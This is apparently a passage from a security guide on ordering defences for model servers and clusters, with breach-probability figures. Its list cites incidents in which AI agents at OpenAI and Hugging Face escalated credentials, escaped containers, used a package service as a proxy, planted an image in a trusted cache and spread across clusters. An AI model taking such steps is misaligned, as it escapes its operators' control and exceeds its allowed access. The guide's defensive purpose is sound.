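Lowering privilege comes last, even though it was the best single measure in the original example, because sorting out file permissions can take an afternoon and the third step may have left little on the host to protect. Once H has fallen from 400 to 40, cutting u to 0.05 saves 0.9 instead of 8.9. A team that has to keep its keys on the same machine should lower privilege much earlier, and anyone who copied a command with `--privileged` should remove that flag on the first day if the server works without it.

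### An order of measures for a large cluster

The chance that an intruder enters at least one server grows with the number of servers. If 50 servers each had the example's yearly chance of 0.0494 and were independent, the chance that at least one would be breached in a year would be 92 per cent. Pinning and mirroring on all of them would lower it only to 72 per cent. Real servers share software and therefore flaws, so the chance of at least one breach is probably lower, but many servers could be breached in the same week. Either way, a cluster's operators should plan for an intruder who is already inside one server.

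1. Give every workload its own narrow credentials. An intruder who takes a key shared by 50 servers needs to break into only one of them. OpenAI had given many research workloads the same credential for an internal package service, and agents exploited a flaw in the service to turn it into an administrator's credential. Lifetimes have to be short as well. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running code in one container to controlling parts of several clusters in under 13 hours, so a token valid for a day could have lasted them the whole way.
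2. Separate workloads from their hosts. The cluster should automatically reject privileged containers that nobody has approved, and code from outsiders belongs in virtual machines. Kernel updates can't wait either. In OpenAI's own network, agents escaped from a container through a Linux flaw that was already public. OpenAI now requires virtual machines for high-risk model code, and Hugging Face has tightened the rules on what its clusters will run.
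3. Restrict the network, including the services that everyone shares. OpenAI's test environment had no direct internet access, but the package service did, and the agents made it send requests for them. A firewall rule for the model servers is worth little if a neighbour they can all reach will fetch any address.
4. Decide in advance who may shut things down. On 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring detected unusual activity from an evaluation, and the staff on call advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary. The intrusion at Hugging Face came two weeks later. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.
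5. Pin models and images, and guard the mirror. Agents in OpenAI's network managed to store their own container image in the internal cache under a trusted image's name. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran it. Requesting the image by its digest and checking the result should have exposed the substitute.

Pinning comes last because it does the least to stop an intruder who is already inside, not because it is difficult. If a cluster deploys everything from the same few templates, one engineer can probably add the hashes while others work on the credentials.

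These measures also need to be independent, so that a single failure doesn't disable them all. OpenAI draws this lesson from the incident, since agents can combine weaknesses that look minor when people assess them one by one. If the same administrator account controls the mirror, the firewall and the store of secrets, anyone who gets that account can undo all the protections. In the original example, a 5 per cent chance of such a shared failure would raise the expected loss with all three measures in place from 0.95 to 1.7.
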